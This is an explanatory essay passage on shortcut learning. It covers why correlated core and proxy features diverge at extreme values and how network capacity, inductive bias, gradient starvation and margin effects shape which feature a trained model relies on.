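# How model capacity and training range change which features a learned system relies on at extremes

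## Two features that agree in training and disagree at extremes

Training changes the adjustable numbers in a machine-learning model until its outputs match the right answers on a collection of examples, in the hope that it will also give right answers on other inputs. Several different rules can usually fit the same examples. If nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, a rule that depends on the animal and a rule that depends on the grass score about equally well, but they give different answers for a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gathers many failures of this kind. One was a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions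 largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Disagreement between two quantities often appears at extreme values. They can move together across the ordinary range, then diverge when one becomes very large. The model's predictions there depend on which quantity it uses, and its score on ordinary data gives little indication of what those predictions will be.

### The terms

A *feature* is a property of the input that a model can compute and use for its prediction. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen made images with three features (shape, texture and colour), each of which they could set separately to one of ten values.

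*Reliance* is how much a model's output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. If recolouring a red triangle blue changes the answer but turning the triangle into a square does not, the model relies on colour. A model can compute a feature without relying on it. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify one feature and could decode the irrelevant features from the inner layers at better than chance.

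The *core feature* determines the right answer on all inputs of interest, including extreme ones. A *proxy feature* usually agrees with the core feature in training but can disagree with it elsewhere. The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures that models must classify as waterbirds or landbirds. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues used it in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). The type of bird is the core feature, and the background, water or land, is the proxy. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), the two agree in 95% of the training images. The other 5% are *counterexamples*, training examples on which the core and proxy features point to different answers.

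Papers also call a proxy a "spurious feature" or a "shortcut". *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats the two words as near synonyms, with "spurious" tending to mean an accident of the dataset and "shortcut" a feature that models pick up easily. Which feature is core depends on the model's purpose. If the model should label habitats, the background is the core feature and the bird is the proxy.

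A model's *capacity* is the range of functions it can represent and learn. Sagawa and colleagues varied it by widening an image network from a width of 1 to a width of 96, and by giving a simpler model anywhere from 1 to 10,000 randomly generated features. A model is *overparameterised* when it is large enough to fit every training example, including exceptions.

The *training range* is the region of inputs that the training data cover, including which combinations of feature values occur. In a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, a network was trained to tell stars from moons. The training stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. Both shapes and all four corners occur in training, but a star at the top left is outside the training range. When the positions no longer matched the shapes in testing, the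 network did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use location rather than shape.

An *extreme input* is one on which some feature takes a value at or beyond the edge of the training range. If a flood model was trained on rivers that never rose above four metres, a five-metre flood is extreme. *Out of distribution* is a wider term. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) uses it for test data from any distribution other than the training one, where features that used to predict the answer may become irrelevant or misleading. The cow on the beach is out of distribution but not extreme, since cows and beaches are both ordinary. The highest flood in the training record is extreme, even though it comes from the training distribution.

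### An example with three rules

Suppose a model has to predict a quantity y that always equals the core feature c. Its inputs are c and a proxy p = c + e, where e is a small error. For example, c could be the reading of an accurate instrument and p the reading of a less accurate one. In the training data, c and e are independent and have mean 0, with standard deviations of 1 for c and 0.1 for e. Here are three rules the model might learn.

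| Rule | Mean squared error in training | Prediction at c = 3, p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Use c | 0 | 3 |
| Use p | 0.01 | 0 |
| Use the average of c and p | 0.0025 | 1.5 |

The error of "use p" is e, so its mean squared error is the variance of e, 0.01. The average of c and p is off by half of e, so its mean squared error is 0.0025. A rule that ignores both features and always answers 0 has a mean squared error of 1, so even "use p", the worst rule in the table, removes 99% of it. Real answers are also noisy. If y equals c plus noise of variance 0.25, the mean squared errors become 0.25 for c, 0.26 for p and 0.2525 for the average, and a test on a hundred examples could not reliably rank them.

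The three rules belong to a larger family of predictions of the form wc + (1 − w)p. Each prediction equals c + (1 − w)e, so without noise its training error is (1 − w)² times the variance of e. At c = 3, p = 0, the prediction is 3w. Setting w = 2 gives the rule 2c − p, which fits the training data exactly as well as p alone but predicts 6 at that point. Training tightly constrains the sum of the two weights but barely constrains how that sum is divided between c and p.

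Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study a general version of this set-up, in which core and proxy are long lists of numbers. They measure how closely the proxy follows the core feature by the variation left in the proxy once the core feature is known, which in the example is the variance of e. To measure reliance on the proxy, they replace the core feature with an unrelated one, as if a truck replaced a boat in front of the same blue water, and take the covariance between the output and the original answer. This covariance is 0 for c, 1 for p and 0.5 for the average.

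Such near-ties occur in practice. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In one of their examples, linear models predict a trait from a person's genetic variants. Many variants almost always occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them causes the trait, so analysts often sort them into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed in the variants they kept. All of them did about equally well on British test data. Their errors varied far more on other people, and a predictor's rank on the British data correlated only weakly with its rank on the other data (a rank correlation of 0.135).

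The epidemic example from D'Amour and colleagues is more directly about extremes. In the textbook model of an outbreak, β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. A disease with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days grows by 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. In the model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first outbreak and under 5% at the peak of the second. They show pairs of fits that match the early data identically but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart.

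Statisticians have long known that two analysts can fit the same data almost equally well with models that rely on entirely different variables. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) uses an older name for this, the "Rashomon effect", after the film in which four witnesses describe one event differently.

A model can also rely on a proxy without a near-tie, when the proxy carries information that the rest of the input lacks. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, in which case the best possible predictor on the training distribution has to use the ink. In the running example, this would happen if the model saw only a blurred version of c. Some weight on p would then lower the training error, and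 more data of the same kind would not remove that weight. Hermann and colleagues allow for this by comparing a model's reliance on the proxy with that of the statistically optimal classifier and counting only the excess as bias.

### The conflict test

A *conflict test* gives a model inputs on which two features point to different answers, so the output shows which feature the model follows. Inputs on which the features agree can't show this. For example, when c = 3 and p = 0, an output of 3 suggests that the model follows c, an output of 0 suggests that it follows p, and an output of 1.5 suggests that it weights both equally.

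Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and showed them to people and to image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network of the period.

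Later work disputes what that result means. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage. When they suppressed one feature at a time, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% with local shapes scrambled. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many of the pictures are hard to recognise, which "shape bias" doesn't show because it is a ratio. A model that gets the shape right on 8% of pictures and the texture on 2% has the same shape bias as a model with 80% and 20%.

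The classifier in the running example answers "positive" when 0.6c + 0.4p is above zero. At c = 1, p = −1, it gives the same answer as a classifier using only c, but at c = 1, p = −2, it gives the same answer as one using only p. A single conflict therefore shows only which feature determines the answer at those strengths, and establishing reliance requires testing conflicts at many strengths. Hermann and colleagues, for example, tested their models on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features.

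### An unchanged distribution and a changed relation

*Why the tails come apart*, a 2014 essay, gives two reasons why correlated features can disagree at extremes. Height helps in basketball, yet many thousands of American men are taller than the average professional player and do not play professionally. Similarly, the fastest servers in tennis are not the very best players. One possible reason is that the relation reverses at the top, so that great height begins to reduce agility. The more general reason is that the features are imperfectly correlated. Even if the relation between height and skill is the same at every height, the tallest person will seldom be the most skilled.

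In that second explanation the joint distribution stays as it was and someone merely looks at its far end. In the running example this means picking out the inputs with the highest p. Their p is high partly because c is high and partly because e happens to be positive, so "use p" overshoots. It does not overshoot by much, since an e that follows the normal curve strays further than 0.5 from zero less than once in a million draws. (Other values for the spread and shape of c and e can make the gap far larger.)

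Alternatively, the relation between the features may change outside the training range. Suppose the cheap instrument's scale ends at 2, and no training example had c above 2. At c = 3 the instrument reads about 2, so "use p" is wrong by about one unit, far more than it ever was in training. The test point c = 3, p = 0 is another example, because it requires e = −3, which is thirty standard deviations from the mean and would never occur in practice under the training distribution.

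When the distribution is unchanged, more data from the same source will eventually include extreme inputs, and errors on them will affect held-out test scores, though only in proportion to how often such inputs occur. When the relation has changed, neither more data from inside the training range nor a held-out test will reveal it. The genetic predictors are also a case of a changed relation, and they show that a relation can change without any single feature taking an extreme value.

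Five causes affect what a model does when the two features disagree. The first is the statistics of the tails, which determine how far p strays from c when the distribution is unchanged. The second is the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit the training data about equally well. The third is capacity, which limits whether the model can compute c and whether it can memorise counterexamples instead of learning from them. The fourth is whether the training data contains such counterexamples, and whether they appear only at moderate values. The fifth is how the learned function extrapolates past the edge of the data, which matters even for a model that relies on the right feature. For example, if the output flattens out beyond c = 2, a model that uses only c will still answer 2 when c is 3.

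## Why correlated features diverge at extreme values

If the joint distribution of two features stays fixed, how far they diverge at extreme values depends on how strongly they correlate and on the shape of their tails. The easiest case to work out is two features, X and Y, that are jointly normal, meaning every weighted sum of them follows the normal curve. Suppose both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their joint distribution then depends only on their correlation r, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical.

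### Two normal features

Any such pair behaves as if Y came from the formula

Y = rX + √(1 − r²) · Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of X. The two weights keep the variance of Y at r² + (1 − r²) = 1. Now take only the cases in which X equals some value x. Z is independent of X, so in those cases it still has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Y therefore has mean rx and standard deviation √(1 − r²).

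| At X = 4 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of Y | 3.6 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of Y | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Expected gap between X and Y | 0.4 | 2 |
| Chance that Y is also at least 4 | 18% | 1% |

The expected gap, (1 − r)x, grows in proportion to x. It is 10% of x for r = 0.9 and 50% for r = 0.5. The relation is no weaker at the extremes than in the middle, because each extra unit of X still adds r to the expected Y and the scatter around that expectation stays the same. But since the gap grows and the scatter doesn't, Y is less likely to equal or exceed X as x increases. With r = 0.9, Y is at least as large as X in 32% of cases at x = 2 and in 18% at x = 4.

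The same formula holds with X and Y swapped, so cases with Y = 4 have an average X of 4r. This is true whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither causes the other. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

In the running example, c and p have a correlation of 0.995. When p = 4, c averages 3.96 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A model that is given only p and minimises squared error would learn to predict 0.99p. This corrects the average overshoot and leaves the scatter, which is no larger at p = 4 than at p = 0. So as long as the distribution stays fixed and normal, a model that predicts c from the proxy p is no less accurate at extreme inputs. People go wrong when they treat p as if it were c, or rank cases by p and expect the top one to have the highest c.

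### The top of one list is seldom the top of the other

Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* explains the problem with ranking using a scatter plot. Two correlated features form a roughly elliptical cloud, which is narrower when the correlation is stronger. An ellipse has no sharp corner at the upper right, so its rightmost point and its highest point are different. For two jointly normal features with r = 0.9, the ellipse that reaches 4 on each axis has its rightmost point at X = 4, Y = 3.6 and its highest point at X = 3.6, Y = 4.

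Lewis also gives a counting argument. Suppose wealth is the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, two independent, normally distributed traits that matter equally. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 500 are three standard deviations above it. Roughly one person in 44 is at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, which includes about eleven of the 500 and probably none of the ten. Those eleven score at least 3 + 2 = 5, while a typical member of the ten scores 4 + 0 = 4. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger, slightly less intelligent group, even though the ten most intelligent people are richer on average.

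The balance between the two effects depends on the sizes of the groups. One reader of the essay estimated that the ten best basketball players among the 1,000 tallest young Americans would be about as good as the ten best among the next 100,000. The first group is about four inches taller on average, but the second has a hundred times as many people.

If a factor correlates with an outcome at r = 0.5, a factor value four standard deviations above average goes with an expected outcome only two above. Lewis mistakenly gives this result for an "R-square of 0.5" and says that such a factor explains half the variance. The share of variance explained is r², so a factor with r = 0.5 explains a quarter. A factor that explained half would have r = 0.71, and the expected outcome would be 2.8 standard deviations above average.

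With two items, the same item ranks highest on both features exactly when the difference in X and the difference in Y have the same sign. These differences are also jointly normal with correlation r, so their signs agree with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 67% for r = 0.5 and 86% for r = 0.9.

No comparably simple formula is known for larger samples. In *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern used simulations to search for the correlation that gives a 50% chance that the same item ranks highest on both variables.

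| Number of items | Correlation needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.91 |
| 193 | 0.92 |

For any fixed r below 1, the chance that the same item has both the largest X and the largest Y approaches zero as the sample grows. Sibuya (1960) proved the underlying theorem in *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*, showing that the largest X and the largest Y in a normal sample become independent as the sample grows. Dombry, Falk and Zott (2015), in *On functional records and champions*, call an item that comes top on every variable a "champion" and show more generally that the chance of a champion approaches zero whenever the maxima become independent in this way.

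When two features have a positive correlation r, the chance that one item has the highest value on both falls more slowly than 1/n, the chance for unrelated features. Gwern writes that it approaches 1/n, but his own simulation for r = 0.25 gives 58% for two items, or 1.16 times 1/n, and 11.1% for twenty items, or 2.22 times 1/n, and the ratio keeps rising. Hwang and Tsai (2010), in *Multivariate records based on dominance*, cite a result by Gnedin on how often the newest item in a normal sample beats all the earlier ones on every variable. Every item is equally likely to beat all the others, so multiplying that chance by n gives the chance that any item does. For two features with positive r, this falls roughly as n to the power −(1 − r)/(1 + r), apart from a logarithmic factor. The power is −1/3 for r = 0.5. With the logarithmic factor included, going from a thousand items to a million then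 cuts the chance about thirteenfold, compared with a thousandfold for unrelated features.

Requiring one item to have both the highest X and the highest Y is also a harsh test of a proxy, because it counts a near miss as a complete failure. The largest of 100 standard normal values averages 2.51, and the largest of ten billion averages 6.45. The item with the highest X has an average Y of r times those figures. With r = 0.9, that is 2.26 and 5.80, or 90% of the average maximum in both cases. In a huge set, then, choosing by a good proxy almost never finds the best item but still finds one nearly as good. Gwern similarly concludes that when the top scorer on X isn't the top scorer on Y, this is no evidence that X doesn't matter to Y. Even with a correlation of 0.9999, the top scorers will differ if the sample is large enough.

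### When extremes come together

How quickly two features diverge at extreme values depends on the shape of their joint tail as well as on r. The *coefficient of tail dependence*, usually written χ or λ, summarizes this tail behavior. Among the cases in which X is in its top 5%, some share also have Y in its top 5%. The coefficient is the value this share approaches as both cutoffs tighten to the top 1%, the top 0.1% and so on.

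| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pair, top 5% | 5% | 24% | 64% |
| Normal pair, top 1% | 1% | 13% | 54% |
| Normal pair, top 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 44% |
| Normal pair, limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t distribution with four degrees of freedom, limit | 8% | 25% | 63% |

If X and Y are jointly normal with correlation r below 1, the chance that a case above a given percentile on X is also above that percentile on Y falls to zero as the percentile approaches 100. This is usually called "asymptotic independence", a name that can mislead because positively correlated variables remain related at any finite cutoff. With r = 0.5, a case in the top 0.1% on X is about fifty times as likely as an average case to be in the top 0.1% on Y, and this ratio grows as the cutoff rises.

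The limit is zero for both r = 0.5 and r = 0.9, although joint extremes are far more common at 0.9. Researchers therefore often also report the residual coefficient η, as *Modeling spatial extremes using normal mean-variance mixtures* (2021) does. Ledford and Tawn introduced η in 1996. The chance that both features are in their top share q falls roughly as q to the power 1/η. For a normal pair, η equals (1 + r)/2, according to *Modeling asymptotically independent spatial extremes based on Laplace random fields* (2015), so it runs from 0.5 for independent features to 1 for identical ones. The name for η varies, and *Robust Estimation of Bivariate Tail Dependence Coefficient* (2014) uses "coefficient of tail dependence".

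The t distribution resembles the normal but has heavier tails. One way to generate a pair from it is to draw a normal pair and multiply both values by the same random factor, which is usually near 1 and occasionally very large. When X is extreme, the factor was often large and moved Y further from zero too, so even a pair with r = 0 has some tail dependence.

Returns on shares are the standard example of extremes that move together. On an ordinary day, news about one company may move its share price and barely affect the others. In a crash, many investors sell everything at once, and the prices of unrelated companies fall together. A bank that fitted a normal model to ordinary days could badly underestimate the chance of such a day. *Second-order expansions for maxima of dynamic bivariate normal copulas* (2017) describes asymptotic independence as the biggest weakness of the normal copula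 for this reason. (A copula describes how variables depend on each other once each value has been replaced by its rank.)

*Probabilities of concurrent extremes* (Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev, 2015) studies the chance that two weather stations record their highest rainfall on the same day. As the record gets longer, this chance approaches a limit, which is above zero if the tails are dependent. For the distributions that describe such maxima in the limit, the limiting chance equals Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Kendall's τ is the chance that two random observations have the same order on both variables, minus the chance that they have opposite orders.

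Two independent heavy-tailed variables have no tail dependence, so heavy tails alone don't make extreme values occur together. The May 2026 blog post *Why the tails (sometimes) don’t come apart* makes this point and identifies two mechanisms that do link extremes, a shared cause and a chain in which one extreme outcome leads to the next. Its example of a chain is Arnold Schwarzenegger, whose bodybuilding titles led to film roles and whose fame then helped him become governor of California.

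The post's numbers are weaker evidence than they look. It estimates that about one person alive would belong to the elite of two fields if success in different fields were independent, and it counts around fifty. But two jointly normal variables with r = 0.5 produce an excess of that size at the top 0.1%, with no tail dependence. The fields were also chosen after the fact, as the post partly concedes. The post also repeats the 1/n error, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with language models.

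Divergence also depends on which part of a feature has the heavy tail. Another reader of Lewis's essay simulated an outcome made of a very heavy-tailed factor plus normal noise. The highest factor values predicted the highest outcomes very well, because the noise was tiny compared with the factor's largest values. In the running example, if c were heavy-tailed and e were normal, p and c would likewise stay closely matched at their highest values. If e had the heavier tail, the highest values of p would be mostly error, which is dangerous for anyone selecting on a flawed score.

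### Selection can reverse a correlation

Looking only at extreme cases also changes the observed correlation. If X and Y are jointly normal, about 2.3% of cases have X more than two standard deviations above average. Among those cases, a correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.57, and one of 0.5 falls to 0.19. The line relating Y to X is the same, but X varies so little that scatter around the line accounts for most of the variation in Y.

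Selecting on the sum X + Y can turn a positive correlation negative. Among cases with exactly the same sum, a higher X means a lower Y, so the correlation is −1. Among cases whose sum exceeds some threshold, the effect is similar but milder. For a normal pair, Cov(X, Y) = [Var(X + Y) − Var(X − Y)] / 4. Keeping only sums more than two standard deviations above average cuts the variance of the sum to about 11% of its original value and leaves the variance of the difference unchanged. A correlation of 0 then becomes −0.79, and one of 0.5 becomes −0.49. Only pairs with an original correlation above about 0.8 remain positively correlated, and even 0.9 falls to 0.37.

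Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. A reader of Lewis's essay gives the example of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Mathematics and verbal scores correlate positively across all candidates but negatively within a single university, because each university tends to admit students with similar total scores. Similarly, a shorter man reaches the top professional basketball league only if he is unusually good at something else, so among professionals height may seem to matter little, or even to do harm. If training data comes only from successful cases, two features that correlate positively in the wider population could correlate negatively in the data.

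### A relation that changes outside the observed range

All these calculations assume that one joint distribution holds everywhere. Nearly all the data are ordinary cases, so the correlation comes mostly from them, and the formulas extend it to the extremes. Even if that assumption holds, r alone doesn't determine the joint tail. At r = 0.5, the coefficient of tail dependence is 0 for the normal pair and 0.25 for the t distribution, and a sample with few extreme cases may not show which distribution applies.

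The theory cannot predict whether the relation itself changes at high values. Lewis guesses that trade-offs like the one between height and agility are common, though he thinks it would be strange if they explained every divergence. If the relation is fixed and normal, average skill keeps rising by r standard deviations for each standard deviation of height, whereas with a trade-off it levels off or falls. Only data from very tall players can show such a trade-off. In a time series, the process that generates the data may also change. One reader of the essay remarks that when newspapers report a "six-sigma" event, the underlying distribution has probably changed.

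For example, when the cheap instrument whose scale ends at 2 reads 2, the normal model estimates c as 1.98 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If c is 3, that estimate is off by about ten standard deviations.

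## How a network chooses among features that all fit the training data

The joint distribution of two features determines how far they diverge at extremes, but not which of them a trained network uses. If a network has enough capacity to compute both the core feature and the proxy, and both fit the training data, which one it uses depends on the inductive bias of training. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the weights in the direction that lowers the training error fastest, and it tends to favour whichever feature is easier to learn.

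### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, which is how often it gives the right answer in training when used alone, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the running example, recording the proxy p in tenths of a unit would make its values ten times as large. This would make p more available but leave its predictivity unchanged, because the values would carry the same information.

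Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data so that they could vary the two properties separately. Each example belonged to one of two classes and had a core value and a proxy value, both drawn from normal distributions whose means depended on the class. Moving the means apart raised a feature's predictivity. The researchers then multiplied each value by an amplification factor, spread it over a list of 100 numbers, and added the two lists to produce the networks' only input.

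The core feature always had 90% predictivity. When the proxy was equally predictive but more amplified, networks relied on it more than the statistically optimal classifier would. With enough amplification, they relied more on the proxy than on the core feature even when the proxy was less predictive. A proxy with 85% predictivity and 64 times the core feature's amplification produced a clear bias, which grew as the researchers added layers.

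Linear models showed little bias, but adding one hidden layer of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, was enough to create it. For a very wide version of this network, Hermann and colleagues derive that the output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and class mean. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a class mean of 1.28 and one of 85% to 1.04, so the output would be more sensitive to the less predictive feature once its amplification was about 1.24 times the other's. However, the proof assumes much less scatter within each class than those predictivities imply. The two sensitivities also first differ in their ninth derivatives, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

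Availability is harder to measure independently in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird's predictivity was 99% and the background's varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background conflicted fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. They infer from this that the background is more available than the bird. That inference would be circular on its own, because availability is supposed to explain the network's preference. Their better evidence is that shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on the birds.

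An earlier experiment by Hermann and Lampinen suggests that availability can be estimated before training. When two features of their images both predicted the label perfectly, networks relied on colour over shape and shape over texture. The features ranked in the same order by how easily a linear classifier could read them from an untrained network. A second experiment used lists of ones and zeros as input, with an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract and a hard one that required combining inputs non-linearly. Networks relied more on the easy feature even when it was 80% predictive and the hard one was 90% predictive.

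### How the easy feature gets ahead

In the running example, availability affects the order in which the model learns features. A linear model starts with zero weight on both c and p, and gradient descent reduces its squared error in small steps. Training then has a fast stage followed by a slow one. The table gives the rule the model has learned by the end of the fast stage.

| Scale of the inputs | Rule after the fast stage | Prediction at c = 3, p = 0 | How many times slower the second stage is |
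|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers for p ten times as large | 0.01c + 0.98p | 0.03 | 10,400 |
| Same scale | 0.50c + 0.50p | 1.49 | 400 |
| Numbers for c ten times as large | 0.99c + 0.01p | 2.97 | 10,200 |

The fast stage removes at least 99% of the original error in all three cases. If training stops there, the choice of units determines whether the model relies on c or p, but if training continues long enough, the model learns the rule "use c" in every case, because only that rule has zero error. Similarly, the linear models of Hermann and colleagues had a single best solution, which probably explains why amplification affected them so little.

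Classifiers usually minimise a different measure of error, *cross-entropy*, which penalises a network for assigning a low probability to the right answer. Let m be the network's score in favour of the right answer, with negative values favouring the wrong one. For two classes, the strength of an example's pull on the weights is 1/(1 + eᵐ). At the start m is near zero, so every example has a pull of about 0.5. The weights for the easy feature grow fastest and soon raise m on most examples. The pull falls to 0.12 at m = 2, 0.018 at m = 4 and 0.0025 at m = 6. The weights for the harder feature depend on the same pull, so if they have barely changed by then, they grow very slowly afterwards. The pull stays strong only on examples that the easy feature leads the network to misclassify.

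This process is called *gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how a feature present in most examples of a class slows the learning of a rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed the theory in *Gradient Starvation* and illustrated it with points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, although the boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

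Their theorem concerns two features that occur together in the training examples. If one is stronger, strengthening it further lowers the network's final response to the other. The proof treats the network as infinitely wide and approximately linear in its weights. Pezeshki and colleagues also propose a remedy, *spectral decoupling*, which penalises large outputs and so reduces the benefit of becoming very confident from one feature. In their example, it restored the curved boundary.

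Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, reported an extreme preference for simple features. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify the data using that feature alone. One of their datasets had 50 coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The first needed a boundary with one piece, and the other 49 needed four pieces each. Shuffling the first coordinate between test examples reduced the networks to guessing, whereas shuffling all the other 49 had essentially no effect. Networks trained on pictures of a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck likewise used only the digit.

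This *simplicity bias* persisted when Shah and colleagues made the simplest feature less reliable than the others, so the bias can lower accuracy even on ordinary test data. Their datasets were artificial, partly because no general definition of a feature existed. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later rigorously defined the bias for networks with one hidden layer and established that they have it.

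The optimiser also affects how well a network learns the harder feature. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, studied a method that takes a trial step in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there and applies it from the original point. They argue that this balances the influence of different examples and slows the learning of features that the network already knows well. To test this, they trained a linear classifier, or *probe*, to read each feature from the last layer of the trained network. On digit-and-vehicle pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, the probe's error on the vehicle was 12.7% after ordinary training and 10.2% after the modified training. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the error on the harder feature fell from 20.9% to 15.1%. The improvement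 on Waterbirds was about as large as the variation between runs.

Even after ordinary training, the probe could identify the vehicle far better than chance. But probes can decode many features from untrained networks, so this result does not show that the network relied on the vehicle or that training taught it anything about vehicles.

Probe error and availability are not interchangeable measures. Springer and colleagues call the feature with the lower probe error the easy one, and on Waterbirds this was the bird, whereas Hermann and colleagues find the background more available. The networks of Springer and colleagues had been pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to recognise birds, and both steps could have made the bird easier for a probe to detect.

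### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

A more recent account uses the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes a network's output on another. In very wide networks the kernel barely changes during training, so it determines in advance which patterns the network learns quickly.

An *eigenfunction* of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across the data that gradient descent learns independently of the other eigenfunctions, at a speed set by its eigenvalue. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the error on the first falls by 99% in the time the error on the second falls by 37%. The two stages in the table above are an example, and the table's last column gives the ratio of their eigenvalues.

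Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, apply this to a linear network trained on clustered data. The proxy agrees with the label in the large clusters, and the small clusters contain the counterexamples. Lim et al. prove that directions close to the large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the proxy first.

Lim and colleagues also prove that the proxy can keep its advantage after training on squared error has finished. Suppose the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, each at distance 1 from the origin. The weight on a cluster's direction then has magnitude s/(v + s), where s is the cluster's share of the data and v is the variance within clusters. If two large clusters hold 45% of the data each and two small ones hold 5% each, a v of 0.1 gives weights of 0.82 for a large cluster and 0.33 for a small one. If v is 0.001,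 the weights are 0.998 and 0.98, so the imbalance almost disappears. Lim and colleagues therefore object to the assumption in Hermann and colleagues' proof that this variance is very small.

Their evidence from real images is weaker. They measured how closely a set of labels matched the top eigenfunctions of a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the shortcut labels matched better than the true ones. But they had chosen the shortcut labels by hand after inspecting the network's predictions, so these labels were bound to resemble something the network had learned easily. An experiment with handwritten digits avoids this problem. Lim and colleagues added a square patch to the images as a proxy, and larger patches had greater measured availability.

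### The dispute over margins

These accounts agree that networks often prefer easy features but disagree about the main cause. According to Lim and colleagues, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute this preference mainly to *margin maximisation* in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Cross-entropy keeps falling as a classifier becomes more confident, even when it already gets every training example right. When a flat boundary can separate the training data, gradient descent on a linear classifier gradually approaches the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example.

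Suppose two features are always +1 for one class and −1 for the other, but the first is multiplied by ten in the input. The largest-margin classifier also gives the first feature ten times the weight, so it contributes 100 times as much to the output. If the features conflict, the second can change the answer only when it exceeds 100 times its usual size. Training longer does not correct this, because both features already fit the data perfectly and there is no error left to reduce.

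The results of Shah and colleagues do not fit a simple version of this explanation, because on their data a boundary that used all the features would have had a larger margin than the straight one the networks learned. The margin explanation could still hold if networks maximise a margin in some other space, where a bent boundary is penalised more heavily. Some theoretical results for very wide networks have this form, but the explanation then depends on which boundaries are simple for the network as well as on the margin.

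Lim and colleagues test the margin account using spectral decoupling, which limits the margin by penalising large outputs. They prove that in a linear network, as the penalty grows without limit, the relative weights approach those from training on squared error. Those weights already favour the large clusters, so limiting the margin doesn't remove the preference. Margin maximisation is therefore not the only cause, though the proof doesn't establish how much it contributes in ordinary networks. The result is also compatible with the curved boundary that Pezeshki and colleagues obtained, since spectral decoupling may reduce reliance on the easy feature without eliminating it.

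Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a bias. Lim and colleagues derive the weights of the best linear predictor for the training distribution under squared error, so these weights favour the proxy whatever algorithm finds them. Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond the statistical optimum as bias. Gradient starvation and margin maximisation can explain this excess reliance, but an imbalance in the data can lead a model to rely on a proxy without exceeding the optimum.

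### A strength score for each feature

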